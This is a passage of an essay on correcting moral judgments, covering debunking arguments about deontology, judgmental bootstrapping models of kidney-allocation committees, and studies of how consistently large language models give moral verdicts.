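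*The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (Greene, 2008) argues that deontologists are rationalizing their emotions. Greene compares them to Alice, who explains her opinions of her dates by their wit or kindness but has liked only those at least six foot four. He says we can recognize a rationalizer by finding a factor that predicts the person's judgments but has no plausible connection to the reasons they give. Emotional reactions predict deontological verdicts, and Greene thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had given people emotions that matched an independent moral truth. He finds it more plausible that philosophers invent theories of rights to justify what they already feel.

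But even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that Alice has been choosing badly. If she thinks about it and finds she doesn't care about height, she should give shorter people another chance. If she does care but had never admitted it, her choices suit her and only her explanations were wrong. A deontologist could likewise give up a theory of rights and keep the verdicts. Greene replies that accidents of evolution cast doubt on the verdicts too, but people who stand by their emotions because those emotions are theirs don't share his premise that such origins discredit them.

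Greene's 2014 article includes another argument, which Lott also sets out:

1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological verdicts, and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.
2. People should rely less on automatic responses, and more on conscious reasoning, when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that they have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it.
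3. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about it without disagreeing about the non-moral facts.
4. The trolley cases are unfamiliar by these criteria.
5. So people should rely less on the responses that favour deontological verdicts in such cases.

Greene compares automatic responses to the preset modes of a camera, which work well for ordinary portraits but not for a kind of photograph nobody has taken before. He thinks the advice in premise 2 holds whatever standard people use to judge whether a problem was handled well. If every judge already accepted that advice, this argument could be a correction for everyone. Many people probably do accept it, just as drivers know their habits may mislead them the first time they drive on ice. But Kass doesn't, since he thought revulsion was a good guide to human cloning, which was about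 as unfamiliar as a problem can be.

The advice also doesn't give the reasoning a goal. Someone who thinks for an hour about whether the push uses the man as a means is also reasoning consciously. Greene answers that deontologists mostly use reasoning to organize conclusions they have already reached intuitively. That may be true of many of them, but someone who still holds the principle against using people as a means after learning where it came from would have to change their standards to accept Greene's conclusion.

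### What does the work

Berker objects that the best version of Singer's and Greene's argument doesn't need the brain research. In that version, deontological intuitions respond to how "personal" a harm is, which doesn't matter morally, so these intuitions carry no weight. The argument would be just as good if the intuitions had nothing to do with emotion, because it depends on a judgment about which features of an act matter morally, and anyone could make that judgment without empirical research.

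Greene replies that an argument can depend on a moral judgment and still need science. The research on juries is useless without the premise that race is irrelevant, but nobody would call the research unnecessary. He adds that nearly everyone agrees that force is irrelevant, so he isn't assuming what he has to prove. Greene is right at least that a shared moral premise allows a debunking argument to correct people by their own standards, and that without the experiments they wouldn't have known how much force affected them.

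Berker's doubts about the larger conclusion are harder to answer. He questions whether deontological verdicts are mainly responses to how personal a harm is. Suppose five people are on a wheeled platform in the trolley's path. Someone can push the platform to safety, but it will then roll downhill and kill a bystander. Berker expects most people to approve, even though the pusher's own muscles set the platform moving. He says that once we know which factor these verdicts do respond to, that factor may no longer seem irrelevant. Greene acknowledges that people also distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. He favours the possibility that science will eventually trace deontological verdicts entirely to factors that everybody regards as irrelevant. But if people come to regard a factor as irrelevant only because of his explanation, they will have revised their standards.

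Berker suggests that deontologists could make the reverse accusation, that consequentialists ignore something that matters, such as the fact that people are separate individuals whose gains and losses don't simply add up. Greene points out that the use of force can't sway someone who consciously counts only deaths. That person's verdicts will be faithful to their standards, but so would the verdicts of a Huck who always turned Jim in.

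Kumar and May (2018), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, propose a more modest use for such arguments. A debunker has to show that something substantially influences a set of moral beliefs and that this influence is irrelevant or otherwise defective. Both are hard to show for a large set of beliefs. For example, passing disgust is clearly irrelevant to moral verdicts but has little effect on them, while people's intentions have a large effect but are hard to dismiss as irrelevant. Kumar and May therefore favour selective arguments that compare similar cases, which they think can lead to rational moral change without general scepticism. Many such arguments will be corrections, because most judges already want to treat like cases alike. But if two judges disagree about whether the cases are alike, the same argument may correct one judge and only provoke the other.

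The philosopher Regina Rini raised a more general problem in 2016. To say that a psychological process doesn't track moral truth, a debunker has to make a moral judgment, such as that force doesn't matter. That judgment also has a psychological cause, and someone can ask whether that cause tracks moral truth. Answering takes another moral judgment, which has its own cause, and so on without end.

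Rini's regress is a serious problem for a debunker who wants to show that a verdict fails to track the moral truth, but less of a problem for corrections, which aim only at faithfulness to a person's own standards. To correct the juror, we need to know that the juror considers race irrelevant, not that the juror is right. This opinion could itself be a slip, as any opinion could, but we would check it against the juror's other standards, not against a moral truth.

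### Faraway strangers and one's own children

Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in front of them but acceptable to ignore starving children overseas. Greene asks us to suppose that people judge the two cases differently only because nearby suffering moves them more, and that it does so only because their ancestors never dealt with anyone far away. If so, he lives in luxury and ignores distant suffering because of an accident of evolution, and he is uncomfortable saying that he is nevertheless perfectly justified.

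People who share this discomfort may already believe that a child's need matters equally at any distance, so for them, giving more to children overseas would be a correction. But faraway strangers usually differ from the drowning child in other ways too: they belong to other communities, many people could help them, and a donor can't see whether the help arrives. Someone who thinks people owe more to their own community can agree that distance doesn't matter and still give most of their money locally. To change that person's mind, Greene would need a premise about communities that they reject.

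A similar argument applies to parents. Greene asks whether he should feel uneasy about loving his own children more than others if he does so only because they share his genes. Most parents would agree that shared genes are a poor reason for love, but they wouldn't conclude that their love needs correcting, because they don't think love needs a good evolutionary cause to be justified. Greene doesn't think a tendency is misguided just because it is an evolutionary by-product, and gives love for adopted children as an example. He leaves open how far debunking should go. The dividing test doesn't settle this either, since a consequentialist may think parents ought to revise their standards.

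### Evolution and every standard at once

Evolutionary arguments can also target all of a judge's standards at once. In the best-known one, the Darwinian dilemma (2006), Street challenges realists to explain why values shaped by natural selection would match independent moral truths. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* gives favouring kin and resenting free riders as examples of the tendencies she has in mind.

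The argument's central claim is that moral judgments needn't be true to help people reproduce. Berker notes that this claim is meant to keep the argument from also discrediting mathematics and science, which depend on evolved abilities too. He isn't convinced by the argument, but he distinguishes it from Singer's. Singer wants to use evolution to discredit the horror of pushing someone to their death but not the preference for fewer deaths, though Berker thinks evolution presumably produced both, directly or indirectly.

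An argument against all of a judge's standards can't correct any particular verdict. It counts as much against the committee member's 62 as against the 55, and leaves the member with no standard for correcting either score. Its effect also depends on one's metaethical view. Street keeps her values and gives up realism. Expressivists can keep their values too, because they never supposed that values had to match an independent truth. Joyce concludes that all moral judgments are unjustified, and many realists reject the argument. A realist who finds it convincing could become a constructivist and still score every patient as before. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't provide an improvement in moral judging that proponents of every metaethical view accept.

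### When the judge has no view of the influence

The dividing test works best when judges know what they think of an influence, but often they have never considered it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and are glad they did it. As Singer recounts, most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the siblings might get hurt, though the story makes clear that they didn't. Eventually many say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

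It is hard to say whether these people already believe that a condemnation needs a reason beyond a feeling. Their search for reasons suggests that they do, though their refusal to give up the verdict is evidence against it. They may hold this standard and fail to apply it, or they may reject it, as Kass does. They may also have had no opinion about it until the experimenter pressed them.

The committee member could be in the same position. Suppose the member gives patients four more points after meeting them in the clinic than when judging them from a file alone, and has never noticed. A meeting can reveal things that a file leaves out, but it can also just make the member like the patient. A colleague might ask whether the member would rather have met every patient or none. If the member answers at once, and the answer fits what the member says about letters from patients' families and phone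 calls from their doctors, the member probably already held the standard. If a persuasive enough colleague could have convinced the member of either answer, the member probably had no such standard yet. But the member might also reach an answer after an hour's thought, through several steps that each seemed reasonable but that someone else with the same standards might not have taken. There may then be no fact about whether the member has corrected the four points or adopted a new standard.

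## Models of a judge that outperform the judge

The committee member may never have noticed giving four extra points to patients they have met, but anyone with the member's past scores could find those points by a simple calculation. List the features of each file, then look for the weights that come closest to reproducing the scores:

score = w₀ + w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × dependent children + w₃ × met in the clinic,

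where the last feature is 1 if the member has met the patient and 0 if not. The standard method, linear regression, picks the weights that make the squared differences between the formula's scores and the member's as small as possible. Suppose it gives every patient 40 points, plus one for each year, five for each child and four for a meeting. A patient whom the member has never met, who would gain 12 years and has two children, then scores 62 at any time of day. Harsh evenings would lower the 40 a little, but would hardly affect the other weights if the evening files were much like the morning ones.

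The formula uses only the member's own verdicts. If its weights match the member's standards, replacing the member with the formula lets a machine correct the member purely by those standards. Psychologists have built such models since the 1960s, a technique they call bootstrapping, and have often found that the model predicts outcomes better than the judge it imitates.

### Clinicians and their formulas

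Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how psychotic the same 861 personality-test profiles looked, all from patients diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, using the test's 11 scales and ignoring the diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31.

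The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 formulas outperforming the clinicians they modeled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the clinicians in 72% of comparisons. This is more surprising because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on interactions between the scales, which a weighted sum can't represent.

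Other studies mostly agree. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts a 1971 study in which a model of a graduate admissions committee predicted students' success better than the committee did, though neither predicted it well. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, found that models of experts were more accurate than the experts in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurate in one and equal in two. The largest review, by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined nearly 320,000 judgments from 259 settings. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcome, and models of those people 0.64. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings.)

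### The lens-model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judging to looking at the world through a lens made up of cues, such as test scores. In 1964 other researchers turned this picture into an equation for the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the outcome, rₐ:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The equation uses two formulas based on the same cues, one fitted to the outcome and the other to the judge's verdicts. G, called matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and is high when the judge weighs the cues much as the first formula does. Rₑ is how well the first formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how closely the judge's verdicts follow the second. The square roots reflect how much of the outcome and of the verdicts the formulas leave unexplained. C is the correlation between these unexplained parts. It is positive when the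 judge tends to depart from the second formula in the right direction, for example by noticing something that isn't among the cues.

A judge with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.75 and C = 0 has a correlation with the outcome of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. A model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The judge knew enough to reach 0.63, but inconsistency reduced the correlation by a quarter.

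| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Typical clinician (Goldberg) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| All 29 clinicians' ratings averaged (Goldberg) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Average of 259 settings (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The third row is an exception. Averaging the clinicians' ratings had already cancelled much of their noise, so the formula had little left to remove, and using it lost the insight that C measures. A committee that averages its members' scores also removes some noise without a formula. But the average blends the members' standards too, so a member may have no reason of their own to accept it as a correction.

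### When the judge knows something the formula doesn't

A model discards every departure from the formula, including the good ones. In the worked example, the judge would beat the model if C were above about 0.33. Real judges seldom come close to that value. In the settings that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. C was higher when people had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). The models still did better than the judges on average in every type of setting that Karelaia and Hogarth compared.

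Judges do best against a formula when a rare fact overrides everything else. Suppose a committee member learns from a letter in a patient's file that the patient plans to move somewhere without anti-rejection drugs. A formula that counts years and children will miss this. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, grant that experts can catch such red flags but point out that red flags are rare by definition and make compelling stories. Experts therefore tend to see them where they don't exist, and these mistakes can cancel the gains from catching real ones.

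Researchers also usually call Rₛ "consistency", which is misleading because it measures only how well a weighted sum fits the verdicts. A member who deducts points for missed appointments only when the patient could have come is following a rule, perhaps perfectly. If the formula counts missed appointments without the reasons for them, the member will look inconsistent, and the model's "correction" will penalize patients who missed appointments because they were in hospital.

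### Random weights

If models outperform the judge because they preserve what the judge knows, the judge's particular weights should matter. Dawes had already reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that formulas with random weights could beat real judges. Yu and Kuncel tested this more thoroughly with records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a sum of the seven ratings under randomly chosen weights. In one version they used the same weights for every candidate, and in another they drew new weights for each one. They repeated each version 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

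| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Seven ratings simply added up | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for the sample | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

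Random weights, applied consistently, beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run for the other two samples. But all the weights were positive, so a candidate never lost points for good leadership. Somebody still had to know which qualities to rate and whether each counted for or against a candidate, and the psychologists supplied the seven ratings. Given those ratings and the right direction for each, applying the weights consistently mattered more than their exact values.

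The individual psychologists may have been more consistent than the results suggest. Each sample pools the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, because each psychologist saw too few candidates to be analysed separately. Even if every psychologist had followed a fixed rule, differences between their rules would have made the pooled ratings look inconsistent.

These results weaken the claim that bootstrapping corrects judges by their own standards. A model of the member may do better than the member, but if almost any steady formula would do as well, the model's success is no evidence that it has captured what the member cares about. This hardly matters when predicting job performance, but in moral judgment people often disagree about the weights. Suppose Eva would gain 20 years from a kidney transplant and has no children, while Frank would gain 12 and has two. If a formula gives one point per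 year gained and three per child, Eva wins by 20 to 18. If it gives five per child instead, Frank wins by 22 to 20. Both formulas are steady and would give most patients similar scores, but they rank Eva and Frank differently.

### Without an outcome to check

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it even when information about the outcome is missing or vague. It therefore seems well suited to moral judgment, since a hospital can find out how long a transplanted kidney lasted but not whether the right patient received it. However, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that bootstrapping worked better when the outcome was objective than when it was subjective or a test score.

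For a realist, the moral truth takes the place of the outcome. A formula based on bad standards can do as much harm as Huck's principles. If G in the worked example were −0.9, the model would do worse than the judge, with a correlation with the truth of −0.63 compared to the judge's −0.47.

People who doubt that there are moral truths can still ask whether the formula matches the member's settled view of the files better than the member's own scores do. Suppose the member scores 100 files twice, some weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlate 0.64. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, a single set of scores correlates √0.64 = 0.8 with the settled view. Suppose also that the formula correlates 0.75 with the member's scores on files it wasn't fitted to. Noise in those scores lowers this figure, and dividing by 0.8 to correct for it gives a correlation of about 0.94 with the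 settled view, compared with 0.8 for the member's own scores.

But a settled view can contain systematic errors, and the formula copies them. The member deducts six points from smokers in the evening and none in the morning, so with equal numbers of morning and evening files, the formula will deduct three points from every smoker. That is wrong whether the member's standards call for deducting six points or none.

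### A cleaned-up model of kidney decisions

Sinnott-Armstrong has worked with the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer on a proposal for dealing with such slips. They would model people's judgments about who should get a kidney, but correct the model for ignorance and for influences that the people themselves would disown. In a study with Keswani and colleagues, they similarly argue that an AI system should follow changes in people's moral views that come from reflection, but not those due to tiredness, inattention or bias.

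To correct for ignorance, the hospital would give the committee member the missing facts, such as why a patient missed appointments, and fit the formula to the member's new scores. To correct for a disowned influence, it would first have to ask the member which features should count. If the member says that having met a patient shouldn't, the hospital can set that weight to zero. It should include the feature when fitting the formula and zero the weight afterward. If the member mostly meets patients who live nearby, a formula fitted with distance but not meetings will give people points for living near the hospital.

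The correction is therefore only as good as the member's answers about what should count. If the member has no view about meetings, any decision to set that weight to zero is the hospital's. People may also not know which influences to disown, since few would think to mention the order in which they read the files.

### Whose standards, on which day?

The same research group's studies of kidney choices show how hard it is to find stable weights. Boerstler and colleagues gave people the same pairs of patients repeatedly over two weeks. Of the 52 people analysed in their larger study, only five gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. On the three uncontroversial pairs, at least 99% of answers matched the person's usual choice. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes on the other pairs, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7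 seconds on one pair compared with 9.1 when they kept to it. They also changed more often when a formula fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices over all possible pairs.

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
| Different people | 73% |
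| A simulated judge who always follows one fixed rule, different sessions | 89% |

Even the perfectly steady judge's models differed on 11% of pairs, because 60 choices are too few to fit a model exactly. Fitting error could therefore explain more than half of people's apparent disagreement with themselves. People still agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, which is striking, but the comparison understates the gap because the models of different people used every session and so contained less fitting error.

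The 2025 follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, with 404 people, found that 6 to 20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. It also divided people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. For 55 people, the answers were unstable but the models were fairly stable, as we would expect from noise around fixed standards, so these people have the most to gain from a formula. For another 153, both were unstable. Models of this group made more errors than models of people who were stable in both respects (by 16 percentage points with one method), and they tended to get worse over time. This group's standards may have been changing, or they may never have been settled.

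A formula also hides a member's indifference between patients. If it scores two patients 61.2 and 61.1, it will always pick the first, although the member may consider them equal and prefer to toss a coin. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) therefore studies kidney choices without assuming that people always prefer one patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models, whose answers vary less than people's.

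Yu and Kuncel suggest showing judges their own estimated weights and leaving the verdict to them. The hospital could also show the member the files on which the member and the formula disagree most. If the member says "I misread the age", the formula was right, but if the member points to the letter about moving abroad, the formula was missing something. Such a review can change the member's standards, though. When the interviewer asked for their reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered.

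## How steady AI judges are and what else they offer

A formula fitted to the committee member's scores isn't affected by tiredness or mood, but it uses only the features that someone has listed. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, isn't affected by them either, and it can read the whole file, including the letter about moving abroad. It may still make many performance errors, because the experiments on people suggest that tiredness and mood don't cause most of them, and models also make slips of their own.

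### Everyday conflicts in different words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how easily AI models' moral verdicts change. The researchers collected 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum where people describe what they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the stories and could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Another model then rewrote each story in eleven ways that kept the central conflict, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the new versions. On a smaller set of stories, the researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict.

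| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A hint about blame, such as a remark that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| The narrator's viewpoint | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions appeared in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so the model gave free-form advice | 55.0% |

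The last three rows come from 100 unedited stories. On a larger sample of 1,200 texts, the formats that asked for one of the fixed verdicts agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time. Both samples contain equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so they include more hard cases than the forum does. Verdicts that blamed both parties or neither changed far more often than those that blamed only the other party, so the question format probably affects verdicts on typical stories less than it does in these samples.

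Some verdicts would have changed even without edits. When the models judged each unedited story three times, they gave at least one different verdict on 8.3% of stories, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits mattered no more than this chance variation. That is a little generous to the models, because a story counted towards the 8.3% if any of its three verdicts differed, whereas each edited story had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. Even so, trivial edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, nearly double the 3.9% for its unedited stories.

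A language model's answers vary by chance because it builds them piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from a list of probable continuations. An operator can switch this randomness off, and σ, the spread of the noise, is then zero whenever the model reads exactly the same text. But the hospital wants the same score for the same patient however a nurse writes up the file, and σ measured across different write-ups includes the effect of their wording.

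Not all the changes of viewpoint were slips. A first-person narrator chooses which facts to mention, and a careful judge may allow for that. In one story, a man had questioned whether his anxious girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him. Someone could defend that change by arguing that people who see nothing wrong with what they did are more likely to be at fault. It is harder to think of a standard by which the position of the instructions should matter.

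Extra reasoning didn't help much. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the question format varied. They rechecked their conclusions mainly on stories where verdicts were already unstable.

### Yes, no and the order of the options

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans in the first study of their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. People tend to prefer inaction to action in such cases, and the preprint reports that the models preferred it even more. A second study with 490 people found this again, and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. Those models' advice could therefore depend on whether someone asked "Should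 I report it?" or "Should I keep quiet?"

The preference for inaction could be a moral standard, since many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, but a preference for the word "no" could hardly be one. Other early results were similar. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers changed considerably when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)".

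Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates such tendencies from the view underneath. Take a dilemma in which someone could break a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₁ be the chance that a model endorses breaking the rule when "yes" means endorsing it ("Do you approve?"), and p₂ the chance when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂.

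Stance and pull both run from −1 to 1. Suppose that when asked about breaking a rule, a model says 30% of the time that it approves and 90% of the time that it doesn't oppose it. Its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of breaking the rule, and its pull is −0.6, strongly towards answering "no". The model would seem to usually condemn the act if asked only whether it approves, and to nearly always accept it if asked only whether it opposes.

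Huang ran this kind of test 1.35 million times on twenty dilemmas and ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Every model showed some bias of this kind in every configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest, at −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost free of bias on ordinary yes/no questions (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whatever that verdict was. Longer reasoning removed much of Sonnet 4.5's bias, and Opus 5 showed only small effects with maximum reasoning.

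The models' underlying views were also fairly stable. When Huang asked for numerical ratings of each course of action in 24 different ways, the ratings typically varied by only 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1. When the models stated a decision in their own words, with no options to choose from, those decisions correlated 0.87 with the ratings in the typical configuration. These tendencies appeared mainly on dilemmas where a model's rating was close to neutral. This looks a lot like J = s + d, a settled view plus a slip that depends on the question.

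A test of whether models can rank moral wrongs gives less reason to think their views are settled. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and four other models, all with reasoning switched off, which of two wrongs was worse. They drew the pairs from seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and presented them in both orders at six levels of severity. A model that rated disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than disloyalty would have no consistent ranking.

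In 36 of the 60 sets, all 21 choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so only about once in 400 sets, because only 5,040 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 such questions form a ranking. GPT-5.2's choices fitted one in 10 of its 12 sets. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order within each pair changed the result.

Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question in many forms without remembering its earlier answers, so averaging its answers is a natural remedy. This works for Huang's pulls, which cancel when each question appears in both forms. But averaging over different cases can mislead. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over every severity and order, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, that ranking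 matched none of those from the separate sets, so a hospital that relied on it would have been wrong about the standards these models applied.

Two other studies found steadier answers. In *ABHBench* (2026), most models from 2024 and 2025 showed no significant order effects, although o3 (9.6%) and o3-mini (8.9%) did, and every model was steadier on moral choices than on others. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording the questions did not reliably change how often four models put the living creature first. This may be because most of those choices were easy, since such effects tend to disappear when a model's view is far from neutral. All these experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may be steadier still.

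### Steadier without judging better

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to make a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, a better moral judge by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that nobody could satisfy together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, producing eight answers for each. It then compared its own answers in pairs, in both orders, and training reinforced the ones it preferred. The researchers then tested the model on material it hadn't trained on.

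| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the narrator's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options affected fewer than half as many verdicts as before, but nothing else improved much, and two of the results got worse. This is possible because a judge can ignore the order and still be bad at telling which option is better. For example, a program that always gave a kidney to the patient whose surname came first in the alphabet would choose badly, but it would pass every test of this kind because its choices would never depend on the order of the files or the time of day.

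The table doesn't divide neatly into faithfulness and accuracy, though. If two neighbours describe the same quarrel and the model tells each of them that they were in the right, it has judged one case in two ways. By almost any standard, that is as much a performance error as an order effect is. Training removed the order effect but not this other error. Only the fables have an agreed answer, and choosing the moral that a fable is meant to teach is closer to reading comprehension than to knowing what is right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that steadiness in one respect doesn't improve judgment in others, but weak evidence about moral accuracy.

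Other results from the same study support this. After training, the model was less steady at comparing other people's arguments. Its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced order effects to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the narrator's framing in 29.0% of posts. The study used one small model and trained each version only once, so larger models might behave differently. But even for this model, a developer who reported only the 6.6% would give a misleading picture.

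### Two meanings of "competence"

AI researchers describe the gap between steady answers and good judgment differently. In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, explains that they contrast competence with performance, but they don't use the words as linguists do.

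| | In linguistics | In Haas and colleagues' paper |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The rules a speaker or judge has mastered, whatever they are | Giving morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter |
| Performance | The use of those rules on an occasion, slips included | Giving morally appropriate answers, for whatever reason |

Twain's neighbours had full competence in the linguist's sense when they calmly applied the standards of a slave-owning town, but they had no competence about slavery in Haas and colleagues' sense. If Arpaly is right that Huck responded to what made betraying Jim wrong, he showed competence in Haas and colleagues' sense while acting against the principles he had mastered, which were his competence in the linguist's sense. A model that had memorized the answers to well-known dilemmas would perform well without being competent, as Haas and colleagues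 use those terms.

Haas and colleagues want tests that change one detail at a time, some details morally relevant and others not. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and its verdict should be the same whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. To run such a test, someone has to decide which details matter. Most people would agree that the day of the week doesn't, but they would disagree about whether employment matters to who gets a kidney. Haas and colleagues accept that morality varies across cultures and suggest that different cultures may need different tests. A test of faithfulness would require less, because it would check only whether the verdict changes with the details that matter by the judge's own standards.

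Most moral test cases also come with the relevant facts partly picked out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who finds an injured person in the street, notices the injury, and ignores the lighting and the day of the week. A written dilemma usually leaves out such irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues observe that its author also uses words such as "steal" and "lie" to signal what is at stake, and ends by asking for a verdict.

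Researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without expert help and chose the better one. On twelve published dilemmas, every model did at least as well as ordinary people on every measure. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones. On those, three models were worse than ordinary people at spotting the relevant features.

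| Chance of beating an ordinary person's answer at spotting relevant features | Published dilemmas | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

These gaps are modest, and the comparison favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it helped rewrite the new cases. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which could mean either that expertise adds little or that the people choosing between answers didn't recognize it. The models tested are also old now.

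Even so, this kind of failure is easy to overlook and matters to a hospital. The models that missed relevant features were as good as people at explaining why the ones they did name mattered. They seem to have overlooked the missing features, like the committee member who skimmed past the line about two young children, rather than judged them irrelevant. If so, spotting a missed feature would be a correction by the model's own standards, although nobody checked whether noticing it would have changed the models' verdicts.

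*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer and 28 looked at consistency, but only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. There is therefore little evidence on whether a model would ask, without being prompted, why a patient missed appointments.

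### The model's standards or the member's

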